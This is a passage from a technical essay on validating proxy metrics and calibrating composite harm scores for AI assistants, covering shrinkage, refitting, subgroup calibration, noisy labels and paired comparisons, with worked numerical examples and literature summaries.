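In *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple proxy for the cost of different stock-ordering policies. Their full evaluation replayed each policy against real sales data, tracking stock, shortages and orders in transit. The proxy covered one period at a time and ignored backlogs and orders in transit.

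The rank correlation between the proxy and the full evaluation was 0.949, close to the maximum of 1, but the same policy ranked first on both in only 55.0% of cases. A rank correlation can be high because a proxy separates good policies from bad ones, even if it doesn't reliably rank the best few.

In another 24.5% of cases, the proxy chose a different policy from the winner, but the two policies cost the same. In the remaining 20.5%, its choice cost more. The worst tenth of these costlier choices added at least 14.1 units on one dataset, M5, and at least 41,569 on the other, from Walmart. The study's combined planning policy saved an average of 1,261 units on M5 and 35,355 on Walmart over a policy based only on forecast accuracy. The minimum extra cost in the worst tenth was therefore about 1% of the average saving on M5, but more than the average saving on Walmart. The proxy also had an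 unfair advantage because it used sales figures that a real planner would not yet have.

Someone validating a proxy should therefore also work out how much each wrong choice would have cost.

### Building an archive of model changes

For an AI developer, the interventions are changes to its systems, such as new versions, training data, instructions or tools. The reference measure could be expert review of randomly chosen tasks, or an investigation months after release. For each change, the developer would compare the effect on the proxy with the effect on the reference measure.

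Such an archive is likely to be small. The three published archives of online experiments whose size Provenzano could verify hold between 123 and 307 experiments. In METR's study of coding agents, the four Claude models allow only three comparisons between successive models. The test scores rose each time, while the time horizon based on maintainers' decisions rose, fell and rose again. The test scores therefore matched the direction of two changes out of three, and random guessing would do at least that well half the time.

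Simulations in *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* show that a few trials give only a rough estimate of how well effects on a surrogate agree with effects on the outcome. The true agreement was 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five trials of 60 patients each, the typical 95% interval ran from 0.40 to almost 1. With ten trials, it still ran from 0.35 to 0.98. Darmon and colleagues consider checks across settings unreliable with fewer than five past settings and say the estimates are typically stable with ten or more, but the simulations suggest that ten is a bare minimum.

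Each data point requires many expert reviews because the failures are rare. If the true difference in hidden failures were as large as the one between A and B, reviewers would need to examine about 790 tasks per version for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. An archive of ten successive changes has eleven versions, so it would require about 8,700 reviews. Testing the proxy on more tasks would not reduce that number.

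A developer can add data points by deliberately making smaller changes, such as rewriting an assistant's instructions or removing a tool. These help only if they resemble the changes that the proxy will later be used to evaluate. A proxy that works for new instructions may fail for a new training method, much as cholesterol is a useful proxy for the effect of statins on heart disease but not for the effect of hormone therapy. Ten snapshots from a single training run are also too alike to count as ten independent changes.

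Medical researchers never see the same patient both with and without a treatment at the same time. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore assume the worst relationship that the data allow, and give the surrogate little weight if it might point the wrong way. AI evaluators have an advantage because they can run two versions of a system on the same task several times. If experts review the results, the evaluators can see whether warnings occurred on the same tasks as hidden failures. This gives more information about each change, though it does not add changes to the archive.

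If nobody has ever measured the failure, we cannot build an archive, so the case for a proxy rests on an argument about how the failure happens. CAST shows how persuasive such an argument can be even when it is wrong.

### Choosing among candidates

Suppose experts have measured hidden failures before and after 12 past changes to an assistant, and the evaluator is considering three proxies. The figures are invented.

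| | Visible failures | Code-checker warnings | Work that users undo within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hidden failures that it registers | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Same direction as expert review | 7 of 12 changes | 8 of 12 changes | 10 of 12 changes |
| Delay | None | Minutes | 30 days |
| Cost | Very low | Very low | A trial with users |
| How to improve it without reducing hidden failures | Fix only visible failures | Avoid the patterns it looks for | Make work harder to undo |

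The first criterion for a proxy is that it is sensitive to the failure. A count of visible failures includes none of the hidden ones, so it could be useful only if the two happened to rise and fall together. They moved in the same direction for 7 of 12 changes, which is little better than guessing.

Undone work is clearly ahead on agreement across interventions. A useless proxy would match the experts' direction on at least 10 of 12 changes only about 2% of the time, but on at least 8 about 19% of the time. The evaluator tried three candidates, and if all three were useless, the chance that at least one would reach 10 is about 6%, so it would be sensible to test the winner on changes that weren't used to choose it.

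Whether a proxy is too slow or too expensive depends on the decision. Measuring undone work, which takes 30 days, is too slow for a release due tomorrow, but not for one that can start with a small share of users. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023), which draws on experience at a large online company, advises first checking whether a larger, longer or more narrowly targeted experiment would make a proxy unnecessary. If the trial with users would cost as much as reviewing 790 tasks, the evaluator should pay for the reviews.

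To judge whether a proxy resists gaming, the evaluator can ask how a developer might improve it without reducing the failure. If the proxy counts listed code patterns, avoiding them is easy. If it counts how often work is undone, the developer could make work harder to undo, which would be more noticeable but would also make the remaining failures worse. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* recommends keeping a group of users on the old version, without any of the changes chosen using the proxy, and later comparing their results on the reference measure with everyone else's. This safeguard works even if nobody foresaw the problem. The company also refits its proxy every five to six months.

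## Whether dropping a noisy component improves calibration

When a metric combines a count of visible failures with a noisy proxy or detector for hidden ones, dropping the noisy component sometimes improves the calibration of unadjusted scores. But the evaluator can also refit the scores, using past cases with known outcomes to replace each score with the average true harm in similar cases. Refitted scores are calibrated with or without the noisy component, so dropping it only makes them less informative.

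### Level and slope

A score has the right *level* if its average equals the average true harm. It has the right *slope* if differences between scores are the right size, so that systems whose scores differ by 50 differ by 50 in true harm on average. The slope comes from a regression of true harm V on the score M:

slope = Cov(V, M) / Var(M).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. A slope below 1 means the score exaggerates differences between systems, and a slope above 1 means it understates them.

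Medical statisticians check risk predictions in the same way. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe a hierarchy of calibration in which the lowest level requires the right average and the next requires a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope of 1 is not enough to show good calibration, since the luggage scale that always reads two kilos too high also has a slope of exactly 1, because it gets every difference between suitcases right. Yet Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, reviewed 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

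The level can also be right when the slope is wrong. Counting only visible failures makes the scores of assistants A and B too low by 100 on average. Adding 100 to each score makes the average correct and gives 300 for A and 250 for B. But the true costs are 250 for A and 300 for B, so the slope is −1.

### Three slopes

This example uses a large population of systems because two assistants are too few to show how noise matters. Each system does visible harm Y₁, which the evaluator measures exactly, and hidden harm Y₂, which the evaluator measures as Y₂ + e. The noise e averages zero and is unrelated to either kind of harm. Total harm is V = Y₁ + Y₂.

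If the evaluator simply adds the noisy measurement, the score is M = V + e. The noise is unrelated to V, so Cov(V, M) is just Var(V), while the variance of the score is Var(V) + Var(e):

slope with the noisy component = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)).

This fraction is the *reliability* of the score, the share of its variance that reflects real differences. Any noise makes it less than 1. The systems with the worst scores tend to be both bad and unlucky in the test, so their true harm is usually less extreme than their scores.

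If the evaluator drops the component, the score is Y₁, and Cov(V, Y₁) equals Var(Y₁) + Cov(Y₁, Y₂):

slope without it = 1 + Cov(Y₁, Y₂) / Var(Y₁).

The formula no longer includes the noise, but the slope is 1 only if visible and hidden harm are uncorrelated. The visible count understates the differences between systems if those with more visible harm also tend to have more hidden harm, and exaggerates the differences if they tend to have less hidden harm.

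To refit either score, the evaluator multiplies its distance from the average by the slope b and adds the average true harm:

new score = average V + b × (M − average M).

The slope of V on the new score is b × Cov(V, M) / (b² × Var(M)), which is b/b, or 1.

Suppose visible and hidden harm each have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 2.

| Correlation between visible and hidden harm | Slope with noisy component | Slope after dropping it | Slope after refitting either score |
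|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1 |

With no correlation, dropping the component corrects the slope. With a correlation of −0.5, dropping it helps, but the score still shows differences twice as large as the real ones. With a correlation of +0.5, the differences shown are two thirds too large with the component and a third too small without it.

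Dropping the noisy component makes the average score wrong even when it corrects the slope. If systems do 4 units of hidden harm on average, a score that omits hidden harm will be 4 units too low on average, and the evaluator has to add them back. The noisy measurement can be used to estimate this average even if it is a poor guide to any single system, because averaging over 100 systems reduces the variance of the noise from 2 to 0.02. A detector that misses most hidden failures will still underestimate the average, so the evaluator has to correct for the misses first.

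### Shrinking instead of dropping

Suppose the evaluator has restored the average and the two kinds of harm are uncorrelated. If the score includes the raw component, each system's error is the noise e, so the mean squared error is 2. Without the component, the error is the difference between the system's hidden harm and the average, so the mean squared error is 1. Dropping the component therefore gives a smaller mean squared error here, and it does so whenever the noise variance exceeds the component's true variance, whatever the correlation.

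A third option is *shrinkage*, which pulls the noisy measurement towards the average in proportion to its noise. The right multiplier when the components are uncorrelated is the reliability of the noisy component itself:

Var(Y₂) / (Var(Y₂) + Var(e)) = 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3.

If average hidden harm is 4 and a system's measured value is 10, the shrunken estimate is 4 + (1/3 × 6) = 6. The remaining noise contributes (1/3)² × 2 = 2/9 to the mean squared error, and the discarded part of the real differences contributes (2/3)² × 1 = 4/9. The total is 2/3, compared with 1 for dropping the component and 2 for including it without shrinkage.

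It matters that the evaluator shrinks only the noisy component and not the visible count. Halving every difference in the combined score would also give a slope of 1, but it would shrink the visible count too, which the evaluator measured exactly. The mean squared error would therefore be 1, no better than dropping the noisy component.

To choose the multiplier, the evaluator needs to know how noisy the component is. Epidemiologists face the same problem with self-reported diet and exercise. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) explains that if a measurement is unbiased and contains only random error, repeating it provides enough information to correct for the error. The covariance across systems between two independent runs of a test equals the variance of the true scores, so the correlation between the runs equals the reliability, which would be 1/3 here. Averaging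 four runs would cut the noise variance to 0.5, raise the reliability to 2/3 and halve the mean squared error to 1/3.

### Why a refitted score stays calibrated

The formulas so far use straight lines and two components, but the result is more general. Let S be whatever measurements the evaluator keeps, and let the refitted score be the average true harm among all systems with those measurements:

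m = E[V | S].

Now collect all the systems with a refitted score of 300. They may have very different measurements, but for each set of measurements in the collection, the average true harm is 300. The average over the whole collection must then also be 300. The same argument works for every score:

E[V | m] = E[ E[V | S] | m ] = E[m | m] = m.

The score stays calibrated whichever components of S the evaluator drops, by the law of iterated expectations. The proof makes no assumption about how many components S contains or how noisy they are. If the evaluator dropped them all and gave every system the average harm as its score, the score would still be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless for telling systems apart.

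*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) notes that a prediction is calibrated exactly when it is the average outcome given some set of information. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that a score includes the failures that matter. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes that an evaluator can check calibration against the forecast alone, without knowing everything the forecaster knew.

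What the score loses is *resolution*, its ability to separate good systems from bad ones. For a refitted score, the variance of true harm splits into two parts:

Var(V) = Var(m) + mean squared error.

Var(m) is the resolution. If m′ is the refitted score with the extra component and m the one without it, then

error without the component = error with it + average of (m′ − m)².

The last term cannot be negative, so dropping a component never reduces the error of a perfectly refitted score. In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove that this holds for any loss function that rewards a forecaster for giving the correct value, not just squared error. The scores with and without the component do equally well only if the extra information never changes the forecast.

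In the uncorrelated example, Var(V) is 2. The score refitted on visible harm has a resolution of 1 and an error of 1. Adding the shrunken component raises the resolution to 4/3 and lowers the error to 2/3. With a correlation of +0.5 or −0.5, the errors fall to 0.75 without the component and 0.55 with it, because visible harm then carries some information about hidden harm.

For unadjusted scores, dropping a noisy component can either raise or lower the error. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that one forecast's poor calibration may offset another's poor resolution. This is why dropping the component cut the error from 2 to 1 in the example. Refitting the combined score would also have cut it to 1.

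### Refitting on limited data

Perfect refitting requires the true averages, but a real evaluator has to estimate them from a sample. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) treats a prediction model fitted to a finite sample as overfitted, so its expected slope differs from 1 even in new data from the same population. In an extreme case, a line fitted only to assistants A and B predicts a total harm of 450 minus the number of visible failures. It therefore predicts a harm of 450 for an assistant with no visible failures, which is more than the harm from either A or B.

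Each additional component adds another number to estimate. Dropping a noisy component cannot improve the score in theory, but it may in practice when experts have reviewed only a dozen systems. Estimating the multiplier from repeated runs of the test reduces this problem because it does not require expert reviews.

The refitting data must also contain the right outcome. If the evaluator refits to an expert review whose random errors average zero for every kind of case, the errors cancel, because the average reviewed harm at each score still equals the average true harm. But if the evaluator treats the running example's biased detector as the truth, the refitted score will reproduce the detector's mistakes.

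### A new population of systems

The proof averages over one population, so the refitted score can lose its calibration in another. The multiplier of 1/3 was right when true hidden harm had a variance of 1. Suppose the next generation of systems is more alike, with a variance of 0.25, while the variance of the test's noise is still 2. The right multiplier is then 0.25 / 2.25, or about 0.11, so an evaluator who keeps using 1/3 will exaggerate differences in hidden harm threefold.

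*Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (Li, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2026) examines when epidemiologists can measure the noise in one group of people and apply the correction to another. If the measurement error works the same way in both groups, the correction carries over when the true values also have the same variance, after accounting for other known characteristics. The average and the shape of the distribution can differ. If the variances differ, the corrected estimate is biased, but usually less than the uncorrected one.

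In simulations from *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design* (2025), the true slope was 1, and heavy noise reduced the uncorrected estimate to 0.34. A correction from a matching population brought the average estimate back to 1.00. Corrections from populations that did not match gave averages of 1.17 in one case and 0.87 in another. These are much closer to the truth than 0.34, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 51% and 33% of the simulations.

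A change of population can also shift the calibration intercept. *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023) describes a clinical model of disease activity whose calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.78 when researchers tested it on new patients. Its intercept rose from 0.00 to 0.53, perhaps because the outcome was not equally common in the two groups of patients.

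Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this with language models. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap judge, score answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and used GPT-5's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the reference. They then refitted the judge's scores to the reference using answers from one Llama model. The refitted scores had the right average for three other systems: a rerun of the same model, the model with different instructions and a larger Llama model. But they overrated a fifth system, which was deliberately unhelpful, by 0.31. The correction carried over to ordinary changes but not to a system that failed in an unfamiliar way. GPT-5 is only a stand-in for human judgement, so the test cannot detect errors that the two models share.

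In a separate experiment on 9,999 pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan varied how often the first answer won in the data used for refitting. It won about 51% of the time in the test data. When they refitted on data where it won only 30% of the time, the estimated win rate was 0.14 too low, and at 70% it was 0.14 too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average. However, when the win rates in the two datasets matched, its typical error was 0.032, compared with 0.009 for refitting. An evaluator who expects the failure rate to change is therefore better off using the Rogan-Gladen correction or refitting again.

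Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new system with 50 to 200 reference labels. That number is reasonable for a quality score that varies from answer to answer, but it is far too low for hidden failures, since 200 of assistant A's tasks would contain one such failure on average.

### Subgroups where the omitted failure is concentrated

A score can be calibrated for the whole population but wrong for every group within it. In an earlier example, 10% of A's tasks involved deleting or overwriting files and had 32 hidden failures per 1,000, while the other tasks had 2 per 1,000. Suppose visible failures are equally common in both groups. A score refitted on visible failures alone can't distinguish the groups, so it adds the average hidden cost of 50 to both.

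| Per 1,000 tasks | Predicted harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that delete or overwrite files | 250 | 520 |
| Other tasks | 250 | 220 |
| All tasks | 250 | 250 |

A company that uses A mainly to reorganise its archives will suffer about twice the predicted harm, even though the evaluator's check showed perfect calibration. The check of average error that Landesberg and Narayan propose would also pass, and they say it does not rule out errors within subgroups.

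Including the kind of task in S fixes this problem. The refitted score is then the average harm for tasks of that kind with those measurements, so by the same argument it is calibrated within each kind. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach so that a given score means the same thing for different groups of people. However, the evaluator needs to know which groups matter and have reference labels from each.

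Someone who checks many groups will find some that look badly calibrated by chance. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) divide each group's calibration error by the noise expected in a group of that size, then report the worst result. When they left out the division, their measure became noisy.

### Adding components that are each calibrated

Calibrating each component separately does not guarantee that their sum is calibrated. In the uncorrelated example, the visible count is exact, the shrunken measurement of hidden harm is calibrated, and their sum has a slope of 1. If visible and hidden harm instead have a correlation of +0.5, multiplying the hidden measurement by 1/3 still calibrates it on its own, but the slope of true harm on the sum is 1.2. With a correlation of −0.5, the slope is 0.67.

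Each component carries information about the other. When the correlation is positive, a high visible count means hidden harm is probably above average too, and calibrating the hidden measurement on its own leaves out that information.

DiCiccio and colleagues give an example in which neither score measures its outcome exactly. Let S₁ and S₂ be independent scores with an average of 0 and the same variance, and let the outcomes be

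Y₁ = S₁ + S₂ and Y₂ = S₂ + random noise.

Among cases with a given S₁, the average of S₂ is zero, so the average of Y₁ is S₁, and S₁ is calibrated for Y₁. S₂ is also calibrated for Y₂. But the total outcome averages S₁ + 2S₂, while the total score is S₁ + S₂. If the scores are normally distributed, half of any total score comes from S₂ on average, so a total score of 10 corresponds to an average outcome of 15, a slope of 1.5.

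DiCiccio and colleagues prove that the sum is calibrated if each score is calibrated given all the other scores. To achieve this, the evaluator refits each component using every measurement, so the refit for hidden harm, for example, uses both the detector's flags and the visible count. The composite then stays calibrated whatever weights the evaluator later chooses, which helps when people disagree about how much worse a hidden failure is than a visible one. However, each refit has more inputs, and they warn that their most flexible method needs rapidly growing amounts of data as the number of scores increases.

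### Discarding noisy labels or giving them less weight

Noisy labels used for refitting can also be either dropped or given less weight. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, compared the two approaches on nine small classification tasks, such as recognising breast cancer from measurements. They corrupted 10% to 40% of the labels used to train and calibrate each classifier, and kept the test labels clean.

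Liu and colleagues gave each label in the calibration data a loss, which was high when the label contradicted a confident prediction by the classifier. One method treated the labels with the highest losses as noisy and removed those cases. Another kept every case but gave it less weight the higher its loss, down to a minimum of 0.05. Both then fitted a rising curve from the classifier's raw probabilities to the labels. A further version moved the calibrated probabilities back towards the raw ones when many labels contradicted the classifier.

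| Average over 432 test conditions (lower is better) | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw classifier | 0.188 | 0.438 |
| Fitted to all labels equally | 0.147 | 0.424 |
| Fitted after discarding suspicious labels | 0.125 | 0.487 |
| Fitted with suspicious labels down-weighted | 0.113 | 0.409 |
| Down-weighted, with the fallback | 0.122 | 0.396 |

Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Log loss also depends on resolution and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Discarding labels improved calibration but gave the worst log loss of the five methods. Down-weighting labels improved both. With a different type of curve, discarding labels improved both measures, but the result depended on how many cases Liu and colleagues removed. Keeping 80% to 90% of cases worked better than keeping all of them.

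Down-weighting lost its advantage at the highest noise level, with 40% of labels corrupted. Its calibration error was 0.198, compared with 0.185 for the raw classifier, and its log loss was also worse. When the corruption mostly turned positive labels into negative ones, as a detector that misses failures would, down-weighting improved calibration error from 0.185 to 0.146 but worsened log loss from 0.428 to 0.450.

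Hidden failures would be even harder to handle. A correct label on a rare failure contradicts a confident prediction of success, so it looks like a labelling mistake, and both methods would remove or discount it. Liu and colleagues found that down-weighting improved calibration for the less common class on average, but that class made up at least 22.5% of cases in their tasks.

An evaluator who can estimate the labellers' error rates has a better option than guessing which labels are wrong. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, apply the Rogan-Gladen idea to each label:

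corrected label = (label − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the running example, a flagged task counts as (1 − 0.01) / 0.39, or 2.54 failures, and an unflagged one as −0.026. Neither value is meaningful for a single task, but the average over many tasks is the true failure rate. When several people label the same case, Hanada and Futami weight each person's corrected labels by the inverse of their noise variance. If one labeller has a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 4, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 0.8, compared with 1 if the worse labeller were dropped.

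Hanada and Futami tested three refitting methods on four datasets with simulated labelling errors. Refitting to the uncorrected labels made calibration worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and refitting to the corrected, weighted labels improved it in 11 of 12. On one set of income data, the calibration error was 6.6 percentage points before refitting. One method raised it to 9.2 with the uncorrected labels and lowered it to 0.8 with the corrected ones.

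Hanada and Futami also used photographs that people had labelled in an earlier study, with no artificial errors. Refitting to the average of three people's labels cut the calibration error from 2.8 points to 0.5 when they measured it against those same labels, but calibration against the reference labels got worse.

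## Whether dropping a noisy component improves comparisons

A buyer choosing between two assistants needs to know which is better, so the estimated gap between them only has to have the right sign. One method can estimate the size of the gap more accurately than another and still get the sign wrong more often.

### Three ways to compare A and B

Suppose the evaluator gives each assistant 1,000 tasks, the errors in the two tests are independent, and the evaluator knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity exactly. The gap is B's total harm minus A's, so a positive gap favours A. The true gap is 300 − 250 = 50, because B does 50 units less visible harm than A but 100 units more hidden harm.

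The visible gap has a standard error of 17 units, and the corrected hidden gap has a standard error of 13.4 failures, or 134 units at 10 units per failure.

The evaluator can drop the hidden gap, add it in full, or shrink it first. To shrink it, the evaluator needs a prior expectation. Suppose this is that the assistants do equal hidden harm on average, with a standard deviation of 100 units. The multiplier for the hidden gap is then

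100² / (100² + 134²) = 0.36.

| Treatment of the hidden gap | Average estimate of the total gap | Standard error | Root mean squared error | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | −50 | 17 | 101 | 0.2% |
| Added in full | +50 | 135 | 135 | 64% |
| Shrunk towards zero | −14 | 51 | 82 | 39% |

The root mean squared error combines bias and noise. With shrinkage, the average estimate is 64 units too low and the standard error is 51, so the root mean squared error is √(64² + 51²) = 82. This is the smallest of the three, but shrinkage picks the better assistant much less often than adding the noisy estimate in full.

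B causes 50 fewer units of visible harm than A, so if the hidden gap is added in full, A wins when B has more than 5 extra hidden failures after correction. That takes about two more flags on B's work than on A's. With shrinkage, A wins only if the corrected gap exceeds 14 failures, which takes about five and a half extra flags. The expected number of extra flags is 3.9, which is enough for A to win without shrinkage but not with it.

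The choice changes because the evaluator shrinks the component that favours A but not the one that favours B. Multiplying the whole gap by 0.36 would not have changed the choice, because a positive multiplier never changes the gap's sign.

### What the prior assumes

Shrinkage does badly here partly because A and B are an unusual pair under the prior. The evaluator expected no difference in hidden harm, but the true difference was 100 units.

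Suppose instead that the evaluator compares many pairs in which one assistant does exactly 50 units less visible harm and the hidden gap varies as the prior predicts. Compared with always choosing the assistant with less visible harm, adding the estimated hidden gap in full would avoid an average of 3.7 units of harm per choice. Shrinking the estimate first would avoid 6.7, and knowing the true gap would avoid 19.8. Short of perfect knowledge, shrinkage has the smallest error over these pairs and leads to the best choices.

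The evaluator may have reason to expect a hidden gap. If earlier assistants with fewer visible failures tended to have more hidden ones, the prior mean should favour A. The shrunken estimate is then 0.36 times the measured hidden gap plus 0.64 times the prior mean.

| Prior mean for B's extra hidden harm | Root mean squared error | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 109 | 18% |
| 0 | 82 | 39% |
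| 50 | 60 | 64% |
| 100 | 51 | 84% |

A prior mean of about 22 would favor neither choice. Someone who sets the prior after seeing the visible failures can therefore decide the winner, so the evaluator should set it beforehand, using data from other systems.

More data makes the prior less important. With 10,000 tasks per assistant, adding the hidden gap in full leads to choosing A 88% of the time, and shrinking it does so 83% of the time. Dropping it almost never leads to choosing A, no matter how many tasks the test includes.

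### Cancelling noise that two options share

All these figures assume independent errors. If the same error affects both assistants, the evaluator can remove it by comparing them directly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) makes a general argument for direct comparison in *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*.

In his example, Alice and Bob are choosing between two projects that reduce carbon emissions. Alice estimates how far project X would reduce emissions, then multiplies by her estimate of how much good each unit of reduction does. Bob does the same for project Y. Both are unbiased, and they choose the project with the higher product. But the value of a unit of reduction is the same for both projects, so the better project is the one that reduces emissions more. By estimating that value separately, Alice and Bob add noise that can reverse the projects' ranking.

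Suppose, for example, that X would cut emissions by 110 tonnes and Y by 100, and that Alice and Bob know this exactly. If each estimate of a tonne's value has a typical error of 30%, they will choose Y about 41% of the time.

The weights in a composite can cause the same problem. Suppose one panel of experts reviews A's hidden failures and gives each a weight of 10, while another reviews B's and gives each a weight of 5. The totals are 250 for A and 225 for B, so B wins with the lower total. If both panels had used the average weight, 7.5, the totals would have been 237.5 for A and 262.5 for B, and A would have won.

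A shared factor drops out completely only when the options differ in nothing else. One commenter on the post points out that the two projects would usually also differ in price, so Alice and Bob would still need to know what a tonne is worth in money. Likewise, A and B differ in both visible and hidden failures, so the weight given to a hidden failure affects the choice. The evaluator doesn't need an exact weight, though, because A is better at any weight above 5.

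Another commenter objects that the expected value of X − Y is positive exactly when X has the higher expected value, so a rational person could safely compare separate estimates. Christiano agrees that this holds for fully consistent probabilities, but replies that no real reasoner's beliefs are that consistent. Alice could have corrected her estimate after seeing Bob's, but most pairs of estimates share uncertainties in less obvious ways, and finding every connection would take unlimited reasoning.

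Evaluators of AI systems can often cancel shared noise by giving both systems the same tasks. In the running example, most flags are false alarms. Suppose something about the task triggers them, so that when both assistants complete a task without failure, the detector flags both attempts or neither. The false alarms then nearly cancel in the difference between the assistants. The error of the full estimate falls from 135 to about 75, and the chance of picking A rises from 64% to 75%, without more tasks or a better detector.

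Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise from the choice of test questions from noise caused by a model answering the same question differently each time. Wang recommends comparing every pair of models question by question. Pairing removes the differences in difficulty that affect both models equally, but not the randomness in each model's answers, which the evaluator has to average out by running each question several times. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, also recommends paired tests.

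### Dropping a noisy term or shrinking it

In his post, Christiano also considers the common advice to ignore an estimate whose error bars are too wide. He had often dismissed this advice but came to think it might sometimes be right. One commenter defends it, arguing that if a term in a sum is close to zero on average but has a high variance, leaving it out gives a better estimate.

Other commenters reply that the evaluator should shrink the measurement rather than drop it, and that including the shrunken measurement still makes the sum more accurate. If the noise is a thousand times greater than the signal, the multiplier is so small that shrinking the measurement has nearly the same effect as dropping it.

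Dropping a noisy term is better than adding its raw measurement if the noise variance is larger than the variance of the true values. Shrinking the measurement toward the prior mean is better than either if the evaluator knows that mean and both variances. In practice, evaluators have to estimate these values, and if the estimates are wrong enough, shrinking does more harm than dropping.

Let t² be the variance of the true values around the prior mean and s² the variance of the noise. If the evaluator multiplies the measured deviation by k, the mean squared error is

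k²s² + (1 − k)²t².

Dropping the term means setting k to zero, which gives an error of t². Shrinking gives a smaller error whenever

k < 2t² / (t² + s²).

The right side is twice the ideal multiplier, which is 0.36 in the running example, so any multiplier between zero and 0.71 gives a smaller error than dropping the hidden gap. An evaluator therefore needs only a rough idea of the noise, and when in doubt, shrinking too much is safer than shrinking too little.

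This calculation assumes that the measurement has no bias, and one commenter raises a case where it does. If someone who benefits from a conclusion chooses which arguments to present, including those arguments may make the estimate worse even if each one is valid. The same could happen if a developer ran many safety tests and published only the favourable ones. Shrinking these results towards the average would reduce the damage but not remove it, and leaving them out may be better if the evaluator can't tell how the developer chose them.

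Dropping a component can also save money. Another commenter points out that someone with limited computing time may do better to skip a term and use the time on the others. For the assistants, however, the visible counts contribute a standard error of only 17 units to the comparison, so any money saved by dropping the hidden component would do more good spent on a better detector than on the visible counts.

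### When the shared noise carries information

Removing noise is safe if the noise affects both options equally. Provenzano found a case where it affected them unequally and removing it made rankings worse.

The problem arises in the procedure that online companies use to choose a proxy from past experiments. An experiment estimates a change's effects on the proxy and on the reference measure from the same customers. If one group happens to contain more keen shoppers, both estimates may be too high. Across experiments,

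observed covariance = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the chance errors.

The last term would be there even if none of the changes had any effect. Researchers at Netflix, Google and Booking have developed ways to remove it and so better estimate how closely the true effects agree. Provenzano, of the online fashion retailer Zalando, asked whether removing it also helps choose the best proxy.

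A worked example with two candidates shows why it might not. Call them P and Q.

| | P | Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of chance errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

P, the better proxy, ranks first with or without the correction. But a company has to estimate the observed covariances from a limited number of experiments. Subtracting the chance errors reduces P's lead from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the uncertainty in those estimates unchanged. If the estimated lead had a standard error of 0.4, the uncorrected ranking would be right 98% of the time and the corrected one 69% of the time. The corrected ranking would need 16 times as many experiments to be right as often.

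The example works only if the better proxy also has the larger covariance of chance errors. This is plausible, because that covariance reflects how closely the two metrics are correlated among individual customers, but it isn't guaranteed, as the example of clickbait headlines showed.

Provenzano tested the assumption on 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies, with short-term profit as the reference measure. Provenzano randomly split each experiment's customers into two halves and compared the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on profit in the other. No customer was in both halves, so the chance errors were independent. The ranking of proxies by this measure had a correlation of 0.65 with their ranking by chance errors alone. The 69 candidates provide less evidence than 69 separate metrics would, because 55 of them are combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14, the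 correlation was 0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

Provenzano then simulated archives with the same properties and a known true ranking. Random guessing would put half of all pairs of candidates in the right order.

| Treatment of the shared error | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Kept, with a correction for the proxy's own noise | 0.854 |
| Kept, with no correction | 0.817 |
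| Partly removed | 0.788 |
| Removed, then divided by the variance of the proxy's true effects | 0.730 |
| Removed, then divided by their standard deviation | 0.643 |

Every method received the exact covariance of the chance errors, so poor covariance estimates did not cause the losses. One further method scored 0.421, mainly because it often gave no usable value. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method's score fell from 0.817 to 0.602, behind all but one of the corrections. Its advantage therefore came from the information in the shared error.

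The simulations also show why less biased estimates can rank candidates less accurately. One correction estimated the true correlations with almost no bias, while the uncorrected estimates were 0.19 too low on average. Yet the correction put only 72% of pairs in the right order, compared with 82% without it. A bias shared by every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged, as does omitting a component that is the same for every system, but random error in each estimate can change it.

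#### When removal pays

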